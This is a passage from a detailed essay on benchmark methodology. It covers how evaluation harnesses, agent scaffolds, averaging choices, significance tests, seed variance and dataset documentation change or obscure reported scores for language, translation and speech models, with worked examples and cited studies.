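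In an invented example, a benchmark asks "Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis?" and gives the options A (oxygen), B (carbon dioxide), C (nitrogen) and D (hydrogen). The prompt lists the options but has no worked examples. The model gives "The" a 35% probability of being the first token of its reply, "B" 32%, "A" 20%, and "C" and "D" much less. If the harness compares only the four letters, it records B, which is correct. If it takes the most probable token, it gets "The" and marks the model wrong. If it lets the model finish, the reply is "The gas is not oxygen (A) but carbon dioxide (B)", and the result depends on whether the harness looks for the first letter in brackets or the last.

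Another common method leaves the options out of the prompt and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the words of each answer. Suppose the model gives "oxygen" 2.0%, "carbon" 3.0%, and "dioxide" 60% when it follows "carbon". "Carbon dioxide" then gets 0.03 × 0.6 = 1.8%, so "oxygen" is chosen. Longer answers tend to score lower because each extra word multiplies the total by a number below one, so many harnesses correct for length. Taking the geometric mean per word gives "carbon dioxide" √0.018, or 13.4%, and it is chosen instead.

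| How the harness reads the answer | Recorded answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| most probable of the four letters | B | right |
| most probable token of all | "The" | wrong |
| first bracketed letter in the reply | A | wrong |
| last bracketed letter in the reply | B | right |
| most probable answer text | oxygen | wrong |
| most probable answer text, corrected for length | carbon dioxide | right |

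Worked examples would remove some of this disagreement, because a model that has just seen five solved questions, each ending in a single letter, would rarely start its answer with "The".

### The dispute over LLaMA's MMLU score

In 2023 these details caused a public argument. Meta had reported that its largest LLaMA model scored about 63% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, run by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, the same model scored 48.8%, behind the smaller Falcon 40B.

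Hugging Face investigated the gap and published its findings that June in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* It ran the models through three versions of MMLU, each with five worked examples. The code from the test's makers compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. HELM, a harness from Stanford, took the most probable token from the whole vocabulary. The leaderboard's own harness, from the research group EleutherAI, compared the probabilities of whole answers, including both letter and text. The prompts also differed slightly in wording.

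| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA scored 7.8 points higher than Falcon with the original code but 3.9 points lower with the EleutherAI harness. Switching from the original code to the harness lowered LLaMA's score by 15 points and raised that of GPT-NeoX, an older and weaker model, by 7, so readers couldn't have corrected for the difference by adding a constant. EleutherAI later changed its harness to match the original code.

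### How far harnesses diverge now

Current tests can show much larger gaps. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, and it scores players on how few actions they need compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for one model under two harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the conversation when it grows long. The effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

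| Effort setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness at full effort. The adapter run that scored 99.9% also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098 for the standard-harness run that scored 62.7%. The effect of the effort setting depended on the harness too, changing the score by up to 45 points with the standard harness and by about 3 with the adapter.

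OpenAI had already described the cause in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026). The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

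Anthropic's Opus 5 has an official score of 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3. The team behind Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, reports that the model scored 99.95% in the team's own harness, a still larger jump. The team ran this test itself, and the two scores are comparable only if they come from the same set of games.

Programming tests show smaller effects. Marie's *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (2026) recalls that the developers of SWE-agent raised one GPT-4 model's score by 10.7 points by giving it better software to work with. Test makers can also shrink the effect. Terminal-Bench is a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, earlier versions of the test were very sensitive to time limits and computing resources. Version 4.0 has longer limits and more memory for some tasks, and Anthropic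 found that the choice of harness now matters less. Anthropic scored Opus 5 at 52.3%, and the public leaderboard had 51.8%. Both used the same harness, so their agreement mainly shows that the test gives stable results on different machines.

### What agents add

An agent's scaffold is the software around its model. It contains the standing instructions and tools, passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. Testers also have to set limits on time, steps and tokens, decide how many attempts count, and choose an effort setting. Figures from Anthropic and from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, show how much some of these conditions matter.

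| What changed | Test and model | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| tools | BenchCAD (writing code for machine parts from pictures), Fable 5.1 | 43.7% without, 84.3% with |
| limit on turns | ExploitBench, June–August 2026 (attacking browser flaws), GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% with a limit of 300, 11.5% when it hit fewer limits |
| attempts | SRE-Bench (working out what compiled programs do), GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% in one, 68.7% within four |
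| safeguards | Terminal-Bench 4.0, one model in two configurations | 55.8% as Fable 5.1, 60.9% as Mythos 5.1 |

A reader can't convert a one-attempt score into a four-attempt score. If Sol had the same 55.9% chance on every task and each attempt were independent, it would solve 96% of tasks within four attempts (1 − 0.441⁴). It solved 68.7%, because its failures were concentrated on tasks it could rarely solve.

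The computer an agent works on is usually a container image, a packaged copy of an operating system and its programs. Papers often identify the image by a tag such as "latest", but its maintainers can later attach the same tag to a different image. A digest identifies the image more reliably because it is calculated from the image's contents and changes whenever they do.

The grader also varies, with some tests using programs to check the result and others using another language model. DRACO, a test of research reports, originally used Gemini 3 Pro as its judge, and Google has since withdrawn that model. Anthropic used one of its own models instead. It warns that its scores are not directly comparable with the original ones, because the DRACO paper found that changing the judge can shift scores by 10 to 25 points, though the ranking stayed the same.

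### Four releases in one week

In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI released new models with tables of agent scores. Marie shows that these tables combine the developers' own runs with figures from public leaderboards and rivals' announcements, although they look like results of head-to-head tests. Google, for example, took a score for Opus 5 from Anthropic. Opus 5 was already available and appears in several of the tables, so its scores can be used to check how far the tables agree. The figures below come from Anthropic's system card, OpenAI's announcement and Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3*.

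| Opus 5 on | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 (long programming tasks) | – | 73.7% | 74.0% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a desktop computer), partial credit | 75.4% | 70.2% | 68.3% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 26.9% | 26.9% | 50.3% |

The DeepSWE scores are close. On OSWorld, Anthropic used the August release of the tasks, with later corrections by the test's authors and others that Anthropic had reported to them. OpenAI used only the tasks that work without internet access, and took its Opus 5 score from a run by the test's authors. Astra scored 72.6% on these tasks, 2.4 points ahead of Opus 5. Comparing that 72.6% with Anthropic's 75.4% would put Astra 2.8 points behind.

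On AutomationBench, Astra may be better than Muse Spark 1.3 despite its lower published score, if the comparison of each model with Opus 5 is reliable. Muse Spark scored 49.6% in Meta's table, about 8 points more than Astra's 41.4% in OpenAI's. But Muse Spark was slightly behind Opus 5 in Meta's table, while Astra was 14.5 points ahead of Opus 5 in OpenAI's.

OpenAI and Anthropic used different prompts on FrontierCode, which tests whether a program change is fit to merge into a project. OpenAI gave Astra an extra instruction that included the words "Avoid unrelated cleanup and unnecessary complexity". OpenAI says the instruction resembles one in its own coding product and was not optimised for the test. Astra scored 64.5% on the extended set and Fable 5.1 scored 63.6%. Anthropic had found that Fable 5.1 lost points at high effort by making small changes nobody had asked for, and that an instruction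 to be brief reduced these changes, but it reported scores from the unmodified test. An instruction like Astra's might well have closed the 0.9-point gap.

In OpenAI's table, Astra scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 7.8%. According to a footnote, Astra ran with OpenAI's own harness. Sol ran with the standard harness, on which Astra's best score was 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the first two scores were widely repeated together, and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage had repeated them without mentioning the different harnesses.

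The developers also chose effort settings differently. Anthropic mostly used the maximum and averaged several trials, while OpenAI reported the best score at any effort. Taking the best of several noisy scores raises the result. If six settings were equally good and each score had a standard error of 2 points, the highest would be about 2.5 points too high on average, which is more than Astra's 2.1-point lead over Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Muse Spark's scores came from a maximum setting that Meta was still holding back for safety testing, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding*. That version scored 75.4% on DeepSWE, the highest of the four new models, but customers could not yet use it.

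For the first Muse Spark, Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* describes a general rule of reporting the better of two scores for each rival model, its developer's own and the one from Meta's rerun. This can be fair to rivals because it protects them from a careless rerun, but it also means that scores in the same table may come from different protocols.

### How much papers disclose

Readers could check most of these differences because the developers had written them down, but often that isn't possible. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe spending an afternoon on two SWE-bench Verified scores, about ten points apart, for nominally the same model. They found that the scores came from different scaffolds, but still couldn't tell which one to cite.

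They then audited the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four static ones, which have no tools or multi-step tasks. An auditor scored each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of five kinds of information.

| Information | Agent benchmarks | Static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| benchmark version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| scaffold, tools, limits and environment | 0.44 | not applicable |
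| model and sampling settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| **Mean** | **0.38** | **0.66** |

None of the eight agent papers identified its container image by a digest, and none reported the tokens, money or time needed to run the test. AgentBench scored highest, at 0.70, while SWE-bench and GAIA scored 0.20.

The agent mean is lower because of the version, cost and failure rows. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the scaffold row, which applies only to agents, lowers the mean, but their figures don't support this, because the mean would be 0.36 without that row. The cost row is also scored somewhat inconsistently. MBPP, a static programming test, got full marks for reporting the computing used in training, while SWE-bench got none for reporting the same kind of figure.

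One auditor assigned all the scores in a single pass and, for two of the agent papers, had only the abstract and the code repository. Moghadasi and Ghaderi think a second auditor could change two or three of the individual marks. Changing three marks by half a point each would shift the agent mean by less than 0.04, so the low average is fairly secure, but a single such change would shift a paper's own score by 0.1. The audit covers only the papers that introduced the benchmarks, and later papers that report scores on them may disclose more or less. Moghadasi and Ghaderi recommend that harnesses write out the settings automatically after every run, an idea also found in record formats such as Every Eval Ever and Evaluation Cards.

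Türkoğlu found that 22 of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download, copied at least some scores for rival models. Only eight reran every comparison model under one setup, and another 20 reran some of them. Eight included a third-party evaluation. Rerunning every model may be getting more common, since four of the eight reports that did so were among the ten from 2025. Two language models coded the reports, and a third settled their disagreements. A program confirmed that their quotations were genuine, but no person has checked the coding. The first two models agreed on 82% to 93% of the reports, depending on the question, so the counts could be off by a few.

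### Fixing the conditions, and who gains from it

One remedy is to prescribe the whole setup. In 2024, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI proposed OLMES, a standard that does this for ten multiple-choice tests, including MMLU. It specifies the prompts, five hand-picked worked examples for each test and the correction for answer length. Two teams that follow it should get nearly the same score for the same model.

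A fixed prompt can still suit some models better than others. A weak model may choose well between answer texts but fail to match them to letters, as GPT-NeoX's scores suggest, while a strong model does better when the prompt lists all the options. In the test by Biderman and colleagues, Llama's lead over Falcon also depended on the prompt style. OLMES therefore tests every model both with lettered options and with answer texts alone, and keeps the better score. This works for multiple-choice questions because they have only two common formats, whereas agents can run in many different scaffolds.

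OpenAI makes the same objection to a fixed scaffold. It trains its models to keep their reasoning and runs them that way in its products, so a harness that discards the reasoning tests them under conditions its customers don't encounter. It recommends evaluations that match its products' settings. ARC Prize argues that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games with a minimal harness, and that a shared interface allows like-for-like comparison between companies. Both arguments are reasonable, but for different purposes. A customer choosing an OpenAI product should care more about the 99.9% score, while a researcher comparing Astra with Sol needs scores from one harness. Even then, a minimal harness isn't neutral, because it favors models that write good notes.

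ARC Prize now reports two labelled scores on its leaderboard, one under a standard setup and one under the developer's best setup. Other test organisers could do the same. Readers can use the standard scores to compare models, and the difference between the two scores indicates how much a model's performance depends on its setup.

Reporting two scores costs more than reporting one, and the two best Astra runs together cost about $45,000. The developer's best score also needs its own limits, because a scaffold can do part of the task. When ARC Prize tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it run its own code, Astra wrote maze solvers and planners for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and does not compare them with the human baseline because the people it tested had no such tools.

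## Single scores without a second metric or a measure of uncertainty

Two teams can follow the same protocol and still publish too little for readers to tell which system is better. A single score leaves out every quality that the metric doesn't measure, such as speed or punctuation. If the score is an average, it hides the results on separate parts of the test. A single score also doesn't show how much chance affected it. Authors can usually fill these gaps from their own files, but readers can't do so from the score alone.

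### What 769 translation papers reported

The fullest evidence on how researchers use single scores comes from machine translation. Marie and colleagues read 769 papers from the main conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics between 2010 and 2020, each comparing at least two translation systems. They recorded which metrics each paper used, whether people had also judged the translations, whether the paper tested for statistical significance, and whether it copied scores from earlier papers. If it did copy scores, they also checked whether the systems it compared had used the same data, prepared in the same way.

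| Practice | 2010–2020 | 2019–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| reported BLEU | 98.8% | – |
| reported BLEU and no other metric or human judgement | 74.3% | 82.1% |
| copied scores from earlier papers | – | nearly 40% |
| compared systems that used different data | – | 38.5% |
| relied on BLEU alone, copied scores, compared systems with different data, and used neither SacreBLEU nor a significance test | – | 17.4% (38 papers) |

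Most of these habits became more common over the decade. Authors rarely copied scores before 2015. Significance testing peaked at 65% of papers in 2011 and fell sharply after 2016. *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022) reports that in the last years of the survey, under 30% of papers tested for significance and under 10% confirmed their gains with human judges. Meanwhile, researchers proposed at least 108 metrics presented as better than BLEU. Of these, 89% were never used in a translation paper at these conferences, apart from the papers that introduced them.

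Marie and colleagues checked the data only in papers with copied scores, so nearly every such paper seems to have also compared systems that used different data. Even routine differences in data can change scores a lot. Marie and colleagues trained an English–German system on sentence pairs of up to 120 tokens and got a BLEU score of 30.9. When they lowered the limit to 60 tokens, the score fell to 26.6. Developers often drop long sentences to speed up training, and papers rarely mention it.

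The survey's counts could be off in either direction. If a paper didn't mention a significance test, Marie and colleagues assumed there wasn't one, but they credited a paper with a good practice even if only one of its comparisons followed it.

*Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements* (Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez, 2024) later examined 345 translation papers from two of the same conferences between 2020 and 2023 and found little change in the choice of metrics. Again 98.8% used BLEU, while only 10.4% used COMET, a neural network trained to predict human ratings. More than half referred to SacreBLEU, so use of the standard scoring program had spread much faster than use of a second metric. At least 40 papers, or 12%, ran significance tests.

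Researchers in neighbouring fields use human judges more often. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024) surveyed about 100 papers on programs that write text, and 53 of them combined automatic metrics with human evaluation.

### When a second metric changes the winner

At the 2020 WMT competition, NiuTrans's Japanese–English system had a BLEU score of 26.6, compared with 25.5 for Tohoku-AIP-NTT's. Most papers would treat a lead of 1.1 points as a clear win, and Marie and colleagues found that it was statistically significant. They also scored both systems with chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters instead of words. Tohoku-AIP-NTT scored 0.536 and NiuTrans 0.535, a difference too small to separate them. The competition's human judges also ranked Tohoku-AIP-NTT first.

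A significance test would have made authors who reported only BLEU more confident in a ranking that the human judges reversed, because the test accounts for chance but not for what BLEU fails to measure.

Metrics disagreed just as much two years later. *An Automatic Evaluation of the WMT22 General Machine Translation Task* (2022) tested the differences between systems with BLEU, chrF and COMET. Only five translation directions had a system that was significantly better than all the others on all three metrics. For English to Russian, a group of systems did not differ significantly in BLEU, but nearly all of them differed significantly in COMET.

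A second metric is more useful if it measures something the first one doesn't. BLEU and chrF both count overlap with a human translation, so they share many weaknesses. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a study of dictation software, reports ordinary WER and a version that also counts capitalization errors and missing punctuation. Someone who dictates emails has to correct those too, and ordinary WER usually leaves them out.

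### Cost and size

*Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) argues that a leaderboard which ranks models by accuracy treats the cost of running them as zero. Suppose a simple word-counting model gets 78% on a task, an older neural network 81% and the best large model 92%. Many people would want a small, fast model that gets 85%, but it would not top the leaderboard, so researchers have less reason to build one. Users benefit from any gain in accuracy, even one too small to move a model up the leaderboard, but researchers get no credit there for such a gain.

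Ethayarajh and Jurafsky complain that leaderboards don't reward developers for building more efficient models and that users can't easily find the figures they need. They acknowledge that developers build such models anyway. DistilBERT, for example, is 40% smaller and 60% faster than the language model it imitates, and keeps 97% of that model's performance.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky want leaderboards to require developers to report each model's size, training time, energy use and response time, and to let readers rank the models by what matters to them. They prefer this to including efficiency in the score, because users differ in how much accuracy they would trade for speed. Others had suggested that authors report these figures voluntarily, but Ethayarajh and Jurafsky doubt that authors have enough incentive.

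Some of these figures, such as response time, are hard to compare between papers. Response time depends on the computer and on how many requests the model handles at once, while a model's size is the same wherever it runs. Response times therefore need their own measurement protocol, or a common test on one machine.

### Two averages with different winners

Averages can also hide important differences. In an invented example, two speech recognisers are tested on 10,000 words of clear speech and 1,000 words of noisy speech.

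| System | Clear speech | Noisy speech | Mean of the two rates | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 errors, 5% | 200 errors, 20% | 12.5% | 700 ÷ 11,000 = **6.4%** |
| B | 600 errors, 6% | 120 errors, 12% | **9.0%** | 720 ÷ 11,000 = 6.5% |

B has the lower mean of the two error rates, but A has the lower pooled rate, which is total errors divided by total words. The mean gives both test sets equal weight, while the pooled rate gives every word equal weight. Both are legitimate, and the better choice depends on the speech a user has to transcribe. If more than one word in nine comes from noisy recordings, B makes fewer errors, and otherwise A does. A reader can work this out from the separate results but not from either average.

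The two averages are even more misleading when different papers report different ones. If one paper reports A's pooled rate and another reports B's mean, A seems to lead 6.4% to 9.0%, although the two systems are nearly equal on the pooled rate and B is well ahead on the mean.

A pooled score may also depend on very little of the test set. Moutselos and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology*, studied programs that find blurred or dirty areas in microscope images. Their test set had 24 slides, but four of these contained 70% of the marked pixels that counted towards the score. A standard formula gives the number of equally large slides that would be as informative:

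effective number = (sum of the sizes)² ÷ (sum of the squared sizes)

The formula gave 6.2 for the 24 slides. The uncertainty range around a single pooled F1 score was nearly 0.4 wide, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the two speech test sets above, the formula gives 11,000² ÷ (10,000² + 1,000²), or about 1.2, so the pooled rate is close to a score on clear speech alone.

BLEU normally pools its counts too, which gives long sentences more weight. Cavalin and colleagues recommend averaging sentence scores instead, and report that these averages agreed much better with human judgements. They are right about the weighting, but their result looks doubtful. They also averaged pooled BLEU over many random resamples of each test set. This should have given almost the same figure as pooled BLEU on the test set itself, but the two averaged 0.43 and 0.29, which suggests a mistake in one of the calculations.

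### How secure a first place is

Papers often describe the system with the best average as "state of the art". Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, examined how much support such claims have on ten public leaderboards, mostly by comparing every pair among the top 20 models. Each leaderboard averages results over several datasets, subjects or other parts. Oh applied three checks to the model with the better average:

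- Its average lead must be more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of its leads on the separate parts.
- It must be ahead on more than 60% of the parts.
- Reversing the ranking must require the removal of more than 20% of the parts.

Oh calls a comparison fragile if it fails any of the checks. Just over half of the comparisons were fragile overall, and the share ranged from 39% on MMLU to 75% on a time-series forecasting test.

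On the Open ASR Leaderboard, which covered eight datasets at the time, 46% of comparisons were fragile. In 35% of comparisons, the recogniser with the lower average error rate was ahead on no more than four datasets. In 32%, removing a single dataset could reverse the order. The top two recognisers were only 0.11 points apart.

These rates are high partly because a comparison has to fail only one of three checks. On the speech leaderboard, at most 35% of comparisons failed any given check. A model that does very well on a few datasets may also be the right choice for someone who needs the lowest average. Oh accepts that averages are useful for such decisions but objects to the claim of general superiority.

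Oh found little sign on MMLU that using more datasets makes the rankings more secure. The failure rates were about the same with 7 subjects as with all 57. Adding tests that resemble the existing ones doesn't show whether a model's lead extends to other kinds of task.

Readers can apply Oh's checks to any paper that reports the result for each dataset. However, the checks do not account for chance variation within a dataset, which requires a different kind of test.

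### What item-by-item results add

Suppose that system A answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly and system B answers 82%. If a reader has only these totals, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 1,000 + 0.82 × 0.18 ÷ 1,000) = 1.75 percentage points

B's 2-point lead divided by its standard error, a ratio called z, is about 1.1. By convention, a difference is significant if z is at least 1.96, because two equally good systems would differ by that much less than 5% of the time. B's lead is below that threshold and could easily be due to chance.

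With both systems' answers to every question, the reader can run a paired test. Suppose the answers compare like this:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 780 | 20 |
| **A wrong** | 40 | 160 |

McNemar's test, the usual paired test for right-or-wrong answers, uses only the 60 questions on which the systems disagree. As *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains, the others carry no information about a difference between the two. If the systems were equally good, the 60 questions should split roughly evenly, but they split 40 to 20:

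z = (40 − 20) ÷ √60 = 2.6

This is significant, although the scores are still 80% and 82%. (A common correction for small counts lowers z slightly, to 2.5.)

Authors who copy only a total can't use the stronger, paired test, because its result depends on how many questions the two systems disagree on. Systems with these scores could disagree on as few as 20 questions, which would give a z of 4.5, or as many as 380, which would give a z of 1.0.

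The 60 disagreements in the example would be unusually few for two unrelated language models and are more like what one would expect from two versions of the same model. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models. It found that on many tests, in a paired comparison of two models with similar scores, the standard error of the difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. In the example that is 1.26 points, which gives a z of 1.6. Readers who have only totals can use this as a rough guide, but they can't tell from it whether a particular pair is typical.

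Wang also calculated how large a lead has to be on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, for models that solve about half of them.

| Available results | Smallest significant lead |
|---|---|
| totals from one run | 11 points |
| totals averaged over many runs | 8 points |
| item-by-item results from one run | 8 points |
| item-by-item results averaged over many runs | 2–4 points |

A paired test can also need fewer questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between scores of 80% and 82%, researchers would need about 6,000 questions if they had only each system's total score. A paired test would need about 1,200 if the systems disagreed on 6% of questions, as in the example.

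### Significance tests for error rates and BLEU

A recording can contain any number of word errors, so McNemar's test doesn't suit WER. Researchers often use the paired bootstrap instead. A program draws recordings at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the original set. It scores both systems on this sample and repeats the process a thousand times or more. If one system leads in at least 97.5% of the samples, the difference is significant at the usual level. *Beyond Word Error Rate* compares systems this way. *SpliceOut* (2021) uses a matched-pairs test from the scoring toolkit of NIST, the US standards institute.

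The ordinary bootstrap treats every recording as independent, but recordings from the same person tend to be similarly easy or hard to recognize. *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap* (Liu and Peng, 2019) therefore divides the recordings into blocks and draws whole blocks at random. If 50 people each recorded 20 sentences and the errors depend mostly on the speaker, the test set is closer to 50 independent items than to 1,000. Ignoring this dependence usually makes the result look too certain.

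The bootstrap also shows why a large lead isn't always strong evidence. Marie and colleagues took Tohoku-AIP-NTT's translations and replaced one sentence with a single token repeated 10,000 times. The BLEU score fell from 25.5 to 18.7, but the difference was not significant. Each random sample has about a 37% chance of leaving out the altered sentence, and without it the two versions are identical. But real systems rarely fail this badly on one sentence, and in the WMT22 evaluation every difference of more than 0.9 BLEU points was significant.

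On a very large test set, chance becomes a minor problem. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed nine models' scores on MMLU, a test of 14,042 questions, from a table in Meta's report on Llama 3. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were not significant. Each would have been significant if tested alone (z between 2.2 and 2.4), but nine models allow 36 comparisons, and Chandrahas corrected for the greater risk that some would look significant by luck. Only the models' total scores were public, so Chandrahas could not run a paired test. Such a test might well have separated these models too, so Chandrahas treats three as an upper limit on the number of non-significant gaps.

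Such tests don't account for differences in protocol, though. Chandrahas notes that Meta's table doesn't show whether the rival models' scores all came from the same harness. Switching harnesses once changed a LLaMA model's MMLU score by 15 points, far more than chance could explain on a test of this size.

Papers that introduce language-model benchmarks rarely report even simple measures of uncertainty, and later papers often copy their tables. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 such papers from leading conferences and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This figure is approximate because two reviewers read 46 of the papers and agreed only moderately across the review's questions.

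Researchers can misread a significance test as well as omit it. Cooper and colleagues warn that finding no significant difference between two systems doesn't show they are equivalent, since the test may have been too small to detect a difference. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) adds that small samples exaggerate the effects they detect. With few items, only an unusually large measured difference is significant, so the published gain is likely to be larger than the real one.

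### Different runs of the same system

A number called the seed determines the random choices that make a language model's answers vary between runs. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models with 20 seeds each. On AIME'24, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the same model's score varied by up to 15 points. Each correct answer adds 3.3 points, so two lucky answers are enough to move a model past several others.

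Researchers still often rely on one run. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) observes that most comparisons on the 2025 edition of the competition use a single pass through the problems. It warns that even five-run averages can differ noticeably from one set of five runs to the next.

Training adds more variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained language models to reason in Greek, and repeated the training of one model so that it had three versions differing only in the random seed. Two versions scored about 76 and the third scored 68.7. No change to the data or training method that the paper tested had as large an effect. Three runs are too few to show how often training goes wrong this way, but a team that had trained only the third version might have rejected a good method.

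Repeated runs can't replace a test that accounts for the choice of questions. In an example from Wang, one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another answers 52. If neither model ever changes its answers, repeated runs will give identical scores. Yet a different set of 100 questions could easily reverse the order, because each model's total would typically vary by about five. Wang criticises the error bars published with Terminal-Bench because they reflect only the variation between runs. Averaging several runs is still worthwhile, as the HumanEval figures show, because it reduces one source of noise and makes a paired test more sensitive.

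### The case for a headline number

A single main score still has advantages. Someone choosing one speech recogniser has to weigh its strengths against its weaknesses, and an average is a reasonable start. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky criticise leaderboards but credit them with driving the development of more accurate models.

Choosing the main score in advance also protects readers from selective reporting. If authors compare two equally good systems on five unrelated metrics, the chance that at least one difference will look significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Authors who pick their main metric after seeing the results can therefore find a win more easily. More metrics help readers only if the paper reports all of them, including those on which the new system loses.

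A headline score needs enough detail beside it for readers to check and recalculate it. A paper on recogniser A above could report a pooled error rate of 6.4%, give the error and word counts for clear and noisy speech, and say that its authors chose pooling before the test. It should also report a second measure that suits the intended use, the model's size, the number of training and test runs, and the spread between runs. If it claims that A beats B, it should give a confidence interval for the difference as well as one for each system. Oh would also have the paper say that A "ranks first on this benchmark" instead of calling it state of the art, and report how many of the datasets A won.

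The most useful addition for later comparisons is a file with the result for every test item. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* released such results for all 19 models it tested. Anyone with a new model can run it on the same items, under the same protocol, and do a paired test against any of the 19 without rerunning the older models. Without the per-item results, they would have to use an unpaired test, which is weaker.

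## Documenting the dataset

Item-by-item results are useful to a later team only if it can identify the exact test items they came from. Researchers have proposed several standard ways of describing a dataset. Most are meant to prevent bias and misuse, so they cover the kind of data in a dataset more than which items a paper tested on.

### What the main proposals ask for

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes that the makers of a dataset answer a list of questions about its purpose, contents, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. The idea comes from electronics, where manufacturers supply every component with a sheet describing its characteristics and recommended uses.

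Bender and Friedman proposed data statements for language data in the same year. These describe whose language a dataset contains and who labelled it, including details such as the annotators' native language. Pushkarna and colleagues proposed Data Cards, which contain similar information, in 2022. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes Data Cards as documentation for teams. Hugging Face has its own version, the dataset card.

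In *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making*, Papakyriakopoulos, Bourke and colleagues (2023) reviewed 220 speech datasets and wrote extra datasheet questions for speech data, such as how many hours the makers recorded, how many they kept, and why they dropped the rest.

| Proposal | Fields that help to compare scores | Fields with other purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheets | number of items, recommended splits, known errors, filtering and labelling, updates, older versions | funding, workers' pay, ethical review, offensive content |
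| Data statements | language variety | background of speakers and annotators |
| Hugging Face dataset cards | data fields, splits | social impact, biases |
| Speech datasheets | hours, speakers, accents, share transcribed, microphones, background noise | consent to publish personal details, fairness of interview questions |

Consent can affect scores too. Contributors to *TutlAit v1* (2026), a collection of Moroccan Tamazight speech, can ask for their recordings to be deleted at any time, and the makers add new recordings to the same dataset. Two teams that download it a few months apart may therefore get different data under the same name. Consent also limits what a datasheet can report. *SteerDuplex* (2026), which presents models for spoken dialogue, gives accent and gender only for contributors who volunteered them.

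In speech recognition, test results also depend on the rules that transcribers followed. The transcribers for *ChildMandarin* (2024), a collection of speech from children aged three to five, wrote numbers as the children pronounced them and kept the stutters. The dataset excludes utterances of fewer than three characters. Researchers who know the transcription rules can choose suitable normalisation for a recogniser that prints digits or removes stutters.

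Even a complete datasheet can't show that two papers used the same data. Gebru and colleagues say they don't intend datasheets for tracking versions or proving what a dataset contains.

### Croissant, a description that software can read

Datasheets and data cards are mostly ordinary prose, which is hard for programs to process reliably. Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues (2024), in *Croissant*, introduced a format that software can read. It covers general information about the dataset, its files, the way the records are organised, and what they mean, including which records are for training and which for testing. This is a shortened, invented example:

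```json
{
  "@type": "sc:Dataset",
  "name": "phone-calls",
  "version": "1.2.0",
  "license": "cc-by-4.0",
  "distribution": [
    { "@type": "cr:FileObject",
      "@id": "calls.zip",
      "sha256": "9f2ce03b..." },
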